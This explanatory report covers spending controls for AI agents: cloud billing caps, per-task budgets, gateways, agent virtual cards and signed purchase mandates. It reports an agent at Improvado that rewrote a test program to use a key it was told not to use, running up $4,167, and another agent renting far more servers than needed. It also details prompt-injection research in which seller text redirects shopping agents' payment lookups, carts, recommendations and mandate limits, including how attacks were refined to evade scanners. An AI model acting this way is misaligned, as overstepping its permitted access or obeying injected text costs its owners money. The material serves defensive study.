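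In the forum post *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a developer described another theft, which ran up about $6,000 in charges within roughly 40 minutes on 28 April 2026. The project had been idle since November. Google's automated systems suspended it shortly after the spike, which prevented further charges but not the $6,000.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes two similar bills at AWS. In the first, attackers took keys from a server belonging to a three-person agency and ran up $14,000 in one day on Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several developers. The agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Its chatbot needed only one cheap model, but the keys gave access to every model on Bedrock.

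In the second case, which involved no thief, an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account in May 2026 and asked it to scan DN42, a hobbyist computer network. The agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, then repeated the setup several times. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. People in the community estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

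| Case | Charges | Duration | Average per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup in Mexico | $82,314 | 48 hours | $286 |
| Idle prototype | About $6,000 | About 40 minutes | $1,500 |
| Three-person agency | $14,000 | One day | $97 |
| Agent scanning DN42 | $6,531 | About a day | $45 |

The last column estimates how far spending would overshoot a cap with a ten-minute delay. Each victim would have lost the cap plus roughly that amount, or more if spending came in a burst faster than the average rate. With a 24-hour delay, three of the four would have lost as much as they actually did, and the Mexican startup about half as much.

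AWS's *Configuring budget actions* explains how a budget can automatically withdraw permissions or act on particular machines when spending passes a threshold. But InfoQ points out that AWS Budgets uses billing data that can be up to 24 hours old, and AWS customers have often had to rely on data that late. In both AWS cases, the first warning was a card charge.

AWS's activity log records server launches within minutes, so InfoQ recommends alerts on launches and rules that forbid agents from renting expensive machines. Such a rule would have blocked the DN42 agent's five servers before they cost anything, regardless of the billing delay.

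Alerts can also miss spending altogether. *Bedrock and a hard place* (Speed, 2026) describes an AWS customer who ran up $30,141 on Anthropic's Claude models in April 2026. The customer had set up an alert for unusual increases of at least $100, but it never fired because AWS billed Claude through its marketplace for other companies' products, which the alert didn't cover. AWS extended the alerts to these models in August (AWS, 2026), but they still don't block anything.

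A rate limit can slow the losses until a cap takes effect. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, a customer can send Claude Opus 5.5 two million new input tokens a minute and receive 400,000 output tokens. At illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, that would cost $20 a minute and reach the tier's $500 cap in 25 minutes. A thief could spend faster by using several models, because each has its own limit. The limit also doesn't count input that Anthropic has stored from earlier requests, which customers still pay for at a reduced price.

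### When a cap stops a working service

Hard caps can shut down services that people depend on, as OpenAI warns its customers. On Google's prepaid plan, every key in every project on the billing account stops working when the balance reaches zero.

A thief can cause such an outage without meaning to. At the rate of the 40-minute theft, a $2,000 cap would last about 13 minutes. The owner would avoid a much larger bill, but their service would stop until someone raised the cap or the month ended. Separate caps prevent someone who steals the key to a prototype from using up the main service's allowance, but they don't help if the thief exhausts a cap on the whole account.

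Billing errors can also cause outages. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a user reported that Google had refused requests for 15 hours, although the project had used only ¥9,089. In *Gemini API 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED*, another user described a live service that stopped working in April after spending $227. One Google page showed that the account's cap had risen to $2,000, but another still listed it in the $250 tier. Google hasn't confirmed either report, and two complaints are too few to show how often this happens.

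### A limit for each task

Microsoft argues that a monthly cap cannot stop one runaway task, because the cap takes effect only after the provider has added up the month's spending, and by then the task is over. This is true of caps that rely on day-old billing data, but less convincing for newer caps that act within minutes, since an agent can run for hours.

The size of a monthly cap is a more lasting problem, because one task can use up nearly all of it. If a team has a $5,000 cap and its tasks usually cost $2 each, a task that gets stuck in a loop on the first of the month can spend almost the whole $5,000, and the team's other tasks then stop too. A limit of $10 per task would stop the loop at about $10 and let the other tasks continue. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* shows how large a single task's bill can become.

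Microsoft's remedy is TokenOps, a system that gives each task an identifier and attaches it to every model call, including calls by sub-agents and other services. TokenOps keeps a running total of the task's cost in a shared record. Before each call, it compares that total with the task's budget and can allow, change or block the call. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and instructs the agent to answer with what it has. When the budget runs out, it blocks all calls until a person resumes the task.

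The shared record corrects a mistake in an early version. A research agent and a summarising agent worked on the same task in separate programs, and each program kept its own count of spending. A $2 budget therefore allowed $4 of spending, even though the system had passed every test.

By default, each program reads a local copy of the total and updates the shared record after the call, so parallel agents can exceed the cap. With a stricter setting, each program reads the shared record before every call, which adds a short delay.

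In 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a task from $0.068 to $0.014 and raised the share of tasks that finished within budget from 67% to 96%. These are Microsoft's own results from a small test that compared TokenOps with agents that had no limits, so an ordinary dollar cap on each task might have achieved much of the saving. The share of tasks finished within budget also doesn't show whether the answers were correct.

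Limits per task don't cap the number of tasks, so the owner still needs a monthly cap on the account.

### Spending limits at a gateway

A gateway can divide one account's spending more finely than the provider does. Cloudflare's gateway, which relays requests to many model providers, lets customers set dollar budgets by model, provider, user, team or application (Cloudflare, 2026). A budget can cover a rolling period, such as the last 24 hours, so an agent can't spend one day's allowance just before a midnight reset and another just after it.

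Cloudflare's gateway normally blocks requests once spending reaches the limit, but customers can have it switch to a cheaper model instead. This lets people keep working, but spending can then continue past the limit.

The gateway also trusts the labels that an application attaches to its requests. An agent that can write its own labels could charge its calls to another team's budget. To address this, Cloudflare was offering selected customers in June 2026 a feature that takes the user's identity from their company's login system.

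AWS added a similar feature in December. Its Bedrock Gateway gives each user and group a dollar budget and enforces it before a request reaches the model, according to AWS's Chinese-language press release on PR Newswire, *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能*.

Companies can also run a gateway from Anthropic with daily, weekly or monthly caps for each developer. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* says that a cap for a whole organisation applies to each member separately, so a $500 cap in a company with 40 developers allows combined spending of $20,000. The gateway adds each request's cost to the total only after the response, so parallel requests can exceed the cap.

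If the gateway cannot reach its database, it lets requests through by default. An administrator can make it refuse them instead, but then a database fault stops everyone's work.

### When the agent finds another key

Improvado, a company that sells software for running AI agents on marketing data, described how its own agents ran up a bill on a second key. The report is first-hand, but Improvado uses it to promote a product with enforced spending limits, and no outside party has confirmed it.

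Improvado was testing agents on simulated customer-service tasks and meant to run them on a subscription it already paid for, so additional runs would cost nothing. A file on the same machine held a key for another provider's service, which charged for every call. The only safeguard was a line in the prompt telling the agents not to use that key.

One night, an agent at Improvado could not finish a run by the intended route, so it rewrote the test program to reach the same models through the forbidden key. By morning the bill was $1,768. Five test runs cost $4,167 in total. The key had no spending cap, and no alert went off. Improvado also had trouble tracing the spending because 161 scripts used the same key.

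A cap on the subscription would not have prevented the charges, because they went to a different provider. Capping that provider's account would have limited the loss, but it could also have stopped unrelated work, since 161 scripts used the key. After Improvado removed the key from the file, daily spending on the key fell from about $278 to under $2.

Improvado now recommends a separate capped key for each task, held by a gateway or similar program so that the agent never sees it. This works only if the machine holds no other usable credentials, including ones that cost nothing to use but let the agent delete data.

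## Virtual cards issued to agents

A cap on a cloud account covers only what that provider sells. An agent that buys stationery, flights or software from many sellers needs a payment method they all accept. Several companies now issue virtual cards for this purpose, each consisting of a number, an expiry date and a security code. The company that issues the card can refuse a purchase before the seller is entitled to any money, whatever the agent's program does.

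Stripe's *Issuing for agents* explains how a business can give each agent its own card and rules. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, has a narrower design. According to its *Agent Cards*, the agent gets a new card number for every purchase. The number works at one merchant, up to the amount requested, and expires after the first authorisation or after 12 hours. Mercury (2026), which provides business accounts, announced longer-lasting agent cards in August. The payments news site PYMNTS reported in *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) that by November Corpay and Sunrate were offering them too.

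### From checkout to settlement

A card payment has two stages. At authorisation, the seller asks the issuer to approve the payment, and the issuer approves or declines it. At settlement, the seller collects the money. The owner's limits apply only at authorisation.

Suppose an agent has a card with limits of $100 per purchase and $1,000 a month, and orders $99 of computer supplies from Acme Supplies, a fictional shop in Stripe's guide. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* describes what happens next.

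1. The agent enters the card details at the checkout, and the shop sends an authorisation request through the card network to Stripe.
2. Stripe checks that the owner's balance covers $99 and that the card is active and hasn't expired. It then applies the owner's rules on the size of the purchase, the month's total and the type of shop.
3. If the purchase passes, Stripe forwards the request to the owner's server, which can apply any further rule the owner has programmed. The request includes the shop's name and location, the amount, and notes the owner attached to the card, such as an order number.
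4. If the server approves, Stripe deducts $99 from the owner's available balance and holds it for the shop.
5. The shop collects its money, usually within a day or two. Stripe releases the hold and deducts the final amount.

Like a reservation in a token budget, the hold keeps the agent from spending the same $99 elsewhere while the payment is pending.

The owner's server has two seconds to respond. If it doesn't respond in time, Stripe approves or declines the purchase according to a setting the owner chose, as Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* explains. An owner who relies on the server to enforce a rule should set this to decline. If the owner has no server, Stripe skips the third step and approves any purchase that passes its own checks.

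Nothing checks the limits again at settlement. Freezing a card stops new purchases, but according to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, a seller can always collect on an authorisation approved before the freeze. Hotels, airlines and car rental companies have up to 31 days to do so.

### Charges that exceed or bypass the limit

A seller can collect more than the issuer approved, for example when a restaurant adds a tip. In *Handle Overcaptures*, Airwallex, another card issuer, lists the increases that card-network rules require it to accept.

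| Seller | Largest permitted increase | Most that a $100 authorisation can become |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, bars, taxis, hairdressers and spas | 20% | $120 |
| Hotels and cruise lines | 15% | $115 |
| Car rental | 15% or $75, whichever is greater | $175 |
| Most other online purchases | 15% | $115 |

Sellers sometimes collect even more than this. In an example from Stripe's guide, a $75 authorisation settles at $92, an increase of 23%. The owner can dispute the extra $17 within 110 days of settlement. Stripe suggests having an agent compare the two amounts and start the dispute automatically.

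Mercury's *Agent cards* promises that an agent can never spend above its card's limits. That is a fair description of what Mercury will approve, but an owner should allow for purchases that settle for more than the approved amount. For purchases in a foreign currency, the final amount in the card's own currency also isn't known until settlement.

Hotels can also request more money during a stay, such as $20 for room service on top of an initial $100. This is a smaller problem for the owner, because Stripe treats it as a new authorisation request that the owner's server can decline.

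A spending limit can be hard to choose when the price isn't known in advance, as at a fuel pump. CBNA, a US bank, explains that some pumps request only $1 and later submit the full price, so a $60 purchase can go through on a card with a $50 limit. Other pumps request a large sum first. In an example from Ramp, the pump places a hold of $100 to $300 for $35 of fuel, which a $50 limit would block. Ramp recommends high limits for fuel cards for this reason.

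Some charges reach the card without any authorisation. Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* gives the example of a single-payment card that Stripe cancels after a $15 purchase. A seller then posts a $5 charge without asking for approval. Network rules require Stripe to pay the charge, and the card's owner may have to file a dispute.

HCB, which issues Stripe cards to organisations, warns its developers that sellers can use this method even after a decline. HCB can't block such charges, and they sometimes push an organisation's balance below zero, so a spending limit doesn't cap them. They can be legitimate, as when an airline sells a meal on a plane with no internet connection. Procurify's *Spending card (negative balance)* says the card's owner has to spot and dispute the illegitimate ones.

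A rarer gap occurs when Stripe fails to respond to the card network, which may then approve a payment that Stripe had declined. Stripe holds no money for that payment, but the seller can still collect it.

Limits on total spending over a period can also lag behind purchases. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* says Stripe adds up recent spending on a "best-effort basis" and can take up to 30 seconds to include a purchase. That is much shorter than the ten minutes or more that some cloud providers need, but a program can place several orders in 30 seconds.

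Refunds also complicate the count. Stripe tries to match each refund to the original purchase but calls this "an inexact science", and may match it to an unrelated one. If an owner's software adds refunds back to the budget of the task that made the purchase, an $80 refund matched to another task's purchase gives that task $80 more to spend. It is safer to return the money to the company's balance and let a person decide whether any agent should have it.

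### A sample policy and its worst case

A company might give an office-supplies agent a Stripe card with the following rules. The two dollar limits come from Stripe's own sample.

| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Single purchase | At most $100 |
| Calendar month | At most $1,000 |
| Merchant category | Office supplies and computer equipment only |
| Rule on the company's server | Seller must be on an approved list |
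| No answer from the server | Decline |

The company could pay more than the $1,000 a month that appears to be the worst case. Suppose someone hijacks the agent after it has spent $900, and it places six $100 orders with approved sellers within 30 seconds. Stripe may compare each order with the old total of $900 and approve all six, which brings spending to $1,500. If none of the month's purchases has settled yet and every seller then collects 15% extra, the company pays $1,725.

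The monthly limit resets at midnight UTC, so the agent could do the same again a few minutes later. The company would then pay $3,450.

For one month, the general formula is:

worst case = (*B* + (*n* − 1) × *c*) × (1 + *s*)

Here *B* is the monthly limit, *c* is the limit per purchase, *n* is the most purchases the agent can make within the 30-second delay, and *s* is the largest increase at settlement. Charges without an authorisation would add to the total.

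The company can remove most of this overshoot with its own server. Every request passes through the server before approval, so the server can keep an exact running total and reserve each amount in one locked step. This removes the extra $500 and lowers the worst case for the month to $1,150. To keep the final bill below $1,000, the company would set the limit at $869.

The balance is a second limit, because Stripe declines purchases that the balance can't cover. A company with a single agent could keep only $1,000 in it. If several agents share the balance, though, one can use up the money the others need.

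Stripe's default settings are looser than the sample policy. If the owner sets no spending limits on a card, Stripe applies a default of $500 a day, which allows $15,000 in 30 days. Setting any limit removes that default, so an owner who sets only a $100 limit per purchase has capped the size of each purchase but not the number of purchases.

Limits on particular categories can mislead in a similar way. A limit of $40 a week on fast food doesn't restrict spending in other categories, so the owner also has to block those or set an overall limit.

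### Who can issue another card

The sample policy caps one card, so it limits the agent's total spending only if the agent can't raise the cap or obtain another card. Stripe lets owners change a card's limits at any time with the account's secret key. It also lets some customers ask an agent to create cards and cardholders. An agent with this access could raise its own limit or create another card. A limit on a cardholder covers all of that person's cards, which helps if the agent can create cards but not if it can create cardholders as well.

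Mercury closes this gap by requiring a person to use its app to create an agent card, raise its limit or unfreeze it. The agent can read card numbers only for the cards its owner has assigned to it. Except for charges that exceed the limits at settlement, the most it can spend in a period is the sum of those cards' limits.

Ramp's agents generate a new card for each purchase, so the limit on any one card doesn't cap total spending. The total depends on the "fund" behind the cards, which is a budget with its own rules. According to Ramp's *Payments*, the agent has the same funds and permissions as the employee who connected it. If a finance manager with access to three $20,000 funds connects an agent, the agent could spend up to $60,000, unless Ramp's limits on issuing agent cards stop it sooner. It would be safer for an employee with access to one small fund to connect the agent. Ramp also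 offers a separately funded wallet for automated payments, and the card and fund limits may not apply to it.

### What a merchant category shows

Every seller that accepts cards has a four-digit code for its main line of business, and a virtual card can be restricted to certain codes. Stripe gives the example of a travel agent program that may pay airlines and hotels but not restaurants or shops. If that program were hijacked, it couldn't buy a laptop from an electronics shop.

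However, the code describes the seller, not the goods. Stripe's sample request to the owner's server shows that Acme Supplies sells computer equipment and is charging $99, but not what is in the basket. The request would look the same whether the agent was buying printer cables or a gift card.

Gift cards are a particular problem because they are close to cash. An attacker who hijacked an agent could make it buy one from a permitted shop and send out the code. The company would lose no more than the virtual card's limit, but it would have nothing to return to the shop.

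Ramp's *Limits & restrictions* lists 13 categories that agents may not buy from. Four involve money or something close to it: quasi-cash (such as money orders), financial institutions, securities brokers and gambling. Three cover telemarketing and subscription marketing, where a small first payment can lead to many more, and three cover medicines and tobacco. The rest are dating services, digital games, and computer network and information services. The list suggests that Ramp is mainly worried about purchases that are easy to turn into cash, hard to stop or legally sensitive.

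These blocks are too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. An agent can't buy plasters for the office first-aid kit from a pharmacy, but it may be able to buy cigarettes or a gift card from a supermarket, which has a different code.

A rule that names the seller is more precise. Ramp ties each card number to one merchant, and Mercury lets companies restrict merchants by name or category, according to CFOtech. Stripe offers built-in rules for individual merchants only to selected customers, but any owner's server can check the seller's name against a list.

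Even this lets an agent buy almost any kind of goods at a shop like Amazon. In a published prompt for Amazon purchases, Ramp tells the agent to set the card's limit to the expected total and to confirm the order with the user before buying. Ramp enforces the limit, but the confirmation depends on the agent following the prompt.

### Purchases the owner didn't want

A spending limit caps how much an agent can pay but doesn't define what it has authority to buy. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent accepts a cheaper quote from another supplier, it stays within the card's limit but goes beyond what the company approved. The new supplier may have worse terms, or the company may not have vetted it.

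Companies usually settle the terms of a purchase before anyone pays. According to PYMNTS's *What Agentic Commerce Can Learn From B2B Payments*, a purchase order refers to a negotiated contract, approved vendors, prices and delivery terms. The card is just one way to pay at the end of that process. In a survey reported by PYMNTS, 57% of chief financial officers said they required two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing payments. An agent with its own card can skip those steps unless the company builds them into the agent's work.

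The simplest unwanted purchase is the wrong item. If an agent orders $90 of toner for a printer the company no longer owns, the company loses roughly what it paid, so the card's spending limit works well to contain the loss.

When an agent agrees to a contract, the company can lose much more than the first payment. Suppose the agent signs up for software at $90 a month with a minimum term of a year. The first charge to the card is $90, but the company has agreed to pay $1,080. Cancelling the card would stop the later payments without ending the contract, and the seller could still demand the money. To cap this kind of loss, the company has to limit what the agent can agree to as well as what it can pay.

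Subscriptions can also outlast the task they were for. A $40 monthly subscription costs $480 a year and may never come near a $1,000 monthly limit. Mercury lists software subscriptions among the uses for its agent cards, so an owner has to review the subscriptions regularly. Stripe allows recurring charges on expired cards, so the owner can't rely on the expiry date to end a subscription and has to cancel the card or deactivate the cardholder.

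An agent may also buy the same thing twice. If the checkout page times out after the agent submits its card details, the agent may assume the payment failed and try again. Both purchases can be within the limit. Ramp's *Agent Card Checkout* instructions tell agents to find out what happened to the first payment before requesting another card.

The company usually pays for such mistakes. Mercury says that a business is responsible for how its agent uses a card, just as it is for an employee's purchases. The business can still dispute charges as usual, and Mercury has a separate fraud process for card details stolen by an outsider. It is less clear who would pay if an outsider used a prompt injection to make the company's own agent buy something, since nobody stole the card details. American Express's *The next generation of commerce* describes a more generous policy that protects eligible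 customers against charges resulting from an agent's error.

The owner's server can catch some unwanted purchases by comparing the seller and the price with an approved order. It can't check the contract or the items, because the authorisation request doesn't include them. Visa and Mastercard are working on signed records of what a user authorised, which could provide some of this missing information.

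### Single-use cards

Card details leave the issuer's control when an agent retrieves them. Mercury warns that they then pass to wherever the agent runs, including the company that provides its AI model. A single-use card limits what a thief can do with those details, because the issuer will decline any new authorisation after the first purchase. It also stops an unwanted subscription from renewing automatically and makes it easy to trace each charge to a task.

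Some sellers test a card with a charge of $1 or less before the real purchase. On its single-use cards, Stripe doesn't count such a test as the card's one payment unless the seller collects the money. Stripe allows only one uncollected test per single-use card, so a second would fail.

The main drawback is that the cards don't work for many legitimate purchases. Ramp's agent cards can't pay for subscriptions or for AI services that charge by usage. They also don't support 3D Secure, an extra identity check for online payments, which affects purchases in the UK, the European Economic Area, India, Japan and Australia. Some bill-payment sites reject single-use cards too. A company may give its agent a longer-lasting card for these cases, but that card again needs a monthly limit.

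### Human approval

A person who checks the basket before approving the payment can catch things no card rule can, such as the wrong toner, a gift card or a twelve-month contract. The agent shouldn't be able to give this approval itself. When Nous Research's Hermes agent pays through Stripe's Link wallet, for example, the user has to approve every payment in the Link app.

Ramp's instructions are more flexible, allowing an agent to proceed without asking again if the user has already approved the exact merchant, purpose, total, currency and fund. If the total changes, the agent may continue only within a limit the user has explicitly approved, with no general percentage tolerance. This saves time, but the agent itself judges whether the earlier approval covers the purchase. A hijacked or careless agent could get that wrong, and the issuer would see only a valid request within the fund's limits.

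Two seconds is too short for a person to review a purchase, so someone has to approve it before checkout, or the owner can have the server decline the first attempt and let the agent try again after someone approves it. Either way, the agent has to wait, and the price or stock may change in the meantime.

If an agent makes 60 purchases a day and each takes a minute to review, someone spends an hour a day reviewing them and may start approving routine orders without reading them. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* suggests that people may eventually handle only the exceptions, such as a supplier that suddenly changes its bank account, an unusually large invoice or a payee the company has never paid.

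The company could let the office-supplies agent reorder known items from approved sellers without review, but require a person's approval for new sellers, new items and recurring charges. The approval step would also let the agent ask for exceptions. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* points out that an employee can explain why an unusual purchase makes sense, while an agent's card is just declined.

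## Card-network controls and signed purchase mandates

A card issuer can check the price of a purchase and the name of the seller, but it doesn't know what the user asked the agent to buy. Visa and Mastercard are adding the user's instruction to card payments, and Google has designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for the same purpose. The instruction becomes a mandate, a signed record of what an agent may buy, from whom, for how much and until when. A mandate makes it harder for an agent to exceed its limits, but a purchase can pass every signature and limit check and still not be what the user wanted.

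### A purchase through Visa

Visa Intelligent Commerce lets an agent pay with a user's existing card, using a substitute for the card number. Visa Acceptance Solutions' *Intelligent Commerce* includes a sample request for men's black running shoes in size 10.5, with a limit of $150.

1. The company behind the agent registers it, so that Visa can check the agent's digital signature when the agent requests payment details.
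2. The user adds a card and confirms their identity with the bank that issued it. Visa creates a token, a substitute card number that only this agent can use. The user also sets up a passkey, a login key tied to their phone or computer.
3. The user asks for the shoes and confirms the instruction with the passkey. The fields that Bank of America lists for such an instruction include a description, an amount above which to decline, and an expiry time.
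4. The agent finds a pair for $140 and requests payment details for that amount at that shop. Visa compares this request with the user's instruction.
5. The agent enters the details at the checkout, and the shop requests authorisation. Visa compares the shop's request with the agent's.

The check in step 4 would stop a hijacked agent from requesting $900. The check in step 5 would stop a shop from charging $900 to payment details issued for $140, or a thief from using them at another shop. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, users can also restrict the type of merchant or require a prompt for approval, and these rules load directly into Visa's payment network. The rules therefore don't depend on the agent's program.

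The merchant check must reliably recognise the shop, but the agent may know the shop by its website while the shop's bank identifies it by a different name or number. Visa's overview says a mechanism must be available to link the two identifiers, and describes the product as still in development.

Another of Visa's sample requests is to buy a list of school supplies for under $100 in total. If the agent buys from several shops, Visa can enforce that limit only by keeping a running total.

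The description of the goods gets the weakest protection, because a card authorisation request doesn't normally list the items being bought. Visa could compare the description with what the agent reports it is buying, but a hijacked agent could misreport this.

### Mastercard's tokens and records

Mastercard Agent Pay, announced in 2025, also registers agents and gives them their own card tokens. These tokens let Mastercard and the card's issuer recognise an agent's purchase and apply controls before approving it.

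Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is a signed record of what the user authorised. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) classifies it as evidence for settling disputes afterwards, not as a way to prevent a purchase. The record could help a user get their money back if they asked for running shoes and the agent bought a blender, but it would help the shop if the agent bought an overpriced pair of running shoes within the spending limit.

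### AP2's open and closed mandates

AP2 divides a purchase among several programs. The shopping agent finds the product, a wallet holds the user's payment methods, and a separate approval screen shows the user what they are about to sign. The shop and its payment processor complete the sale. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026.

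Each purchase needs two mandates. The checkout mandate proves to the shop that the user authorised the purchase, and the payment mandate proves to the wallet and the payment processor that the user authorised the payment. Either can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before the agent has chosen anything, while a closed mandate authorises a specific cart at a specific price.

Both closed mandates contain a hash of the cart that the shop signed. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and editing the document changes the code. A dishonest program therefore can't reuse the user's approval of a $48 camera for a $480 one.

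If the user is present, the agent assembles the cart first. The approval screen then shows the camera, the shop and the price, and the user approves both closed mandates. The wallet checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token, which the agent gives to the shop along with the checkout mandate.

A user who will be absent signs open mandates in advance. These might allow the agent to buy one camera for up to $50 from either of two shops. The agent later finds one for $48 and signs the closed mandates with its own key. The shop and the wallet check that the open mandates name this key and that the purchase is within the limits.

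Google assumes in its design that attackers may control any agent. In its security document, as quoted by Louck and colleagues, Google calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and relies on the limits in the mandates to contain the worst-case damage. But those limits are optional, and the software treats an empty list of limits as satisfied. Google's sample agent for absent users sets an amount range and a list of permitted payees, while the one for users who are present sets neither. Users who are present do see the final cart, so their protection depends on how carefully they read it.

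An open mandate can also cover several purchases if the user allows repeats within a total budget. The systems that check the mandate then need a shared total, as they do when sub-agents share a token budget. Aviv and colleagues list parallel reuse of one open mandate as a threat.

| Control | Check before payment | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's limits on amount, merchant and time | Visa compares them with the payment requests | Whether the goods are the right ones |
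| Mastercard's agent token | Mastercard and the issuer can recognise the agent | Whether the agent chose well |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | None, on Louck and colleagues' account | It provides evidence for a dispute |
| AP2's amount range and permitted payees | The shop and the wallet check them, if the mandate includes them | Whether the user meant to set those limits |
| AP2's closed mandates | The shop and the wallet check that they match the cart | Whether the cart matches the request |
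| AP2's receipts | None, because they record the result | They provide evidence for a dispute |

### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

An attacker who can influence the agent before anyone signs a mandate doesn't need to forge one. A seller could do this through product descriptions, which sellers write and the agent has to read to choose between products.

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta tested this in *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026) on a shopping agent that used AP2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it for outdoor basketball shoes and hid an instruction in one product's description. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the request. In ten trials without the hidden instruction, it never ranked an irrelevant product first.

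In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to make the agent reveal a different customer's payment details and succeeded twice. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 6% to 51%. The study also used only one shopping request and measured rankings, so it doesn't show how many users would have approved the wrong shoes.

Louck and colleagues ran a larger test in September on Google's unmodified AP2 sample system, with 51 fictional customers. The user was honest in every case, and the attack came from text that a seller controlled. The researchers used the inexpensive Gemini Flash-Lite models, the default for Google's sample agents.

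| What the seller's text changed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Whose payment details the agent looked up | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| The items, prices or payee in the cart | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Which of two genuine products the agent recommended | 66 of 90 (73%) |

Louck and colleagues reworded the lookup and cart attacks over three rounds. The lookup attack's success rate rose from 32% to 90%, and the cart attack's rose from 14% to 56%. The figures in the table therefore show what a persistent attacker might achieve, and a single attempt would usually succeed less often.

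The attack on the agent's choice is the hardest to detect because it contains no instruction. The seller falsely claims, for example, that the cheaper product is no longer available, and the agent recommends the more expensive one. The cart then contains a real product at its advertised price, and every mandate is valid. A salesperson could mislead a human shopper in the same way, but one false sentence on a web page can mislead every agent that reads it.

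Across 17 Google models, this attack succeeded between 23% and 73% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed the false claim in 41% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 1%. Claude often questioned the claim or proposed checking with the seller, so a model can learn to resist the attack. But more expensive or more capable models weren't reliably more resistant. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the claim 67% of the time, compared with 23% for the much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

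Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials in which the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant read the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the costlier product in all twelve trials, compared with none of twelve when the page lacked the sentence. These samples are small, but the contrast is too large to be chance. An agent normally gets product information from web pages.

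### A limit the user never meant to set

Aviv and colleagues show how an attacker can corrupt the limit itself. No complete AP2 deployment was publicly available, so they built their own test system. They identified 48 threats, eight of them high-risk in at least one of the five designs they considered.

In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50 and then leaves. The seller claims that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that it will name the payee later. The sub-agent that should catch such changes accepts this explanation because an earlier update loosened its instructions. The approval screen presents the extra $30 as a normal checkout allowance, and the user signs.

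The seller later charges $80 for the same camera. The amount is within the signed limit and the agent's signature is valid, so the payment goes through. The cap would still block a $500 charge, but the user has paid $30 more than they agreed to. The mandate also doesn't restrict who may receive the money.

Another demonstration targets the fraud checks around a payment. In Google's sample software, the shopping agent supplies fraud-risk information that the mandate's signature doesn't cover. Someone with a stolen card could run their own agent and have it report that the cardholder had already passed an extra identity check. If the wallet and payment processor accept this claim, they may skip the check that would have stopped the theft.

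### What the defences catch

AP2's own limits, when developers use them, can block some of these attacks. Louck and colleagues collected attacks that had succeeded against 27 models, then applied the limits from Google's sample agent for use when the user is absent.

| Attack | Limit applied | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the payment to another seller | List of permitted payees | 634 of 634 |
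| Raising the price from $349 to $401.35 | Ceiling at the requested price | 534 of 534 |
| Adding an item without changing the total | Ceiling at the requested price | 0 of 597 |
| Promoting a more expensive product | Tight price ceiling | 567 of 567 |

The totals come from running a much smaller set of scenarios on many models, so they mainly confirm that the limits work as written. A larger budget would have allowed the promoted products, and users often leave room because they don't know the exact price.

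Louck and colleagues' own defence, A-VIP, covers some of the gaps. The agent can no longer name the account whose payment details it wants. Instead, it gets a single-use token tied to the user's login, so a seller's text can't redirect the lookup to another customer.

A-VIP also records each product and price when the agent displays them, and compares the signed cart with that record. It rejects items the agent never displayed, changed prices, extra quantities and totals that don't add up. The check caught all seven kinds of altered cart in the tests and rejected no legitimate ones. It works however the seller phrases the attack, because the software compares products and prices without interpreting the text.

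The comparison accepted all 68 carts in which a false claim had changed the agent's choice, because those carts matched what the agent had displayed. For such cases, A-VIP asks the user to confirm when the agent picks a product more expensive than the cheapest one that meets the request, and this check flagged all 68. It also asked for confirmation in all 16 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product where the user had given no budget, and in none of the eight where the user had given one.

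Under this rule, the user isn't prompted when there is a budget, because the budget counts as approval for any purchase below it. For example, a user might set a limit of $150 for running shoes when a suitable pair costs $90. If a false claim steers the agent to a $149 pair, the user gets no prompt and pays $59 more than necessary. The budget limits the loss, but it also removes the prompt that might have exposed the attack. A-VIP could still prompt the user about large price differences when there is a budget, but this would mean more interruptions.

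It also wouldn't detect that the agent had chosen a poor product if that product was the cheapest. The confirmation helps only if the user reads it and can tell that something is wrong, which is difficult if the agent repeats the seller's claim that the cheaper shoes are unavailable.

Scanning product descriptions for suspicious text worked less well. The scanner wrongly flagged 12% of legitimate cases in a demanding test. When attackers could see its verdicts and try again, 79% of their instructions to change the cart got past it. Debi and colleagues also recommend such filters and independent checks on access to customer data, but they didn't test either.

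For the $80 camera, Aviv and colleagues propose a fixed rule outside the model. A seller's text could state a price or fee, but could never justify raising the user's limit. The approval screen would show the exact maximum and warn the user if the payee wasn't restricted. It would also block signing if the maximum was above the amount the user originally requested.

They also built a scanner that helps developers find weaknesses before release. It found 14 of 18 threats in their test systems, including all six in a design where the buyer's and seller's agents share tools. In a shopping agent made up of several sub-agents, it missed the weakness that lets a seller's false context influence a mandate. The camera attack relies on that weakness, so a clean scan wouldn't rule the attack out.

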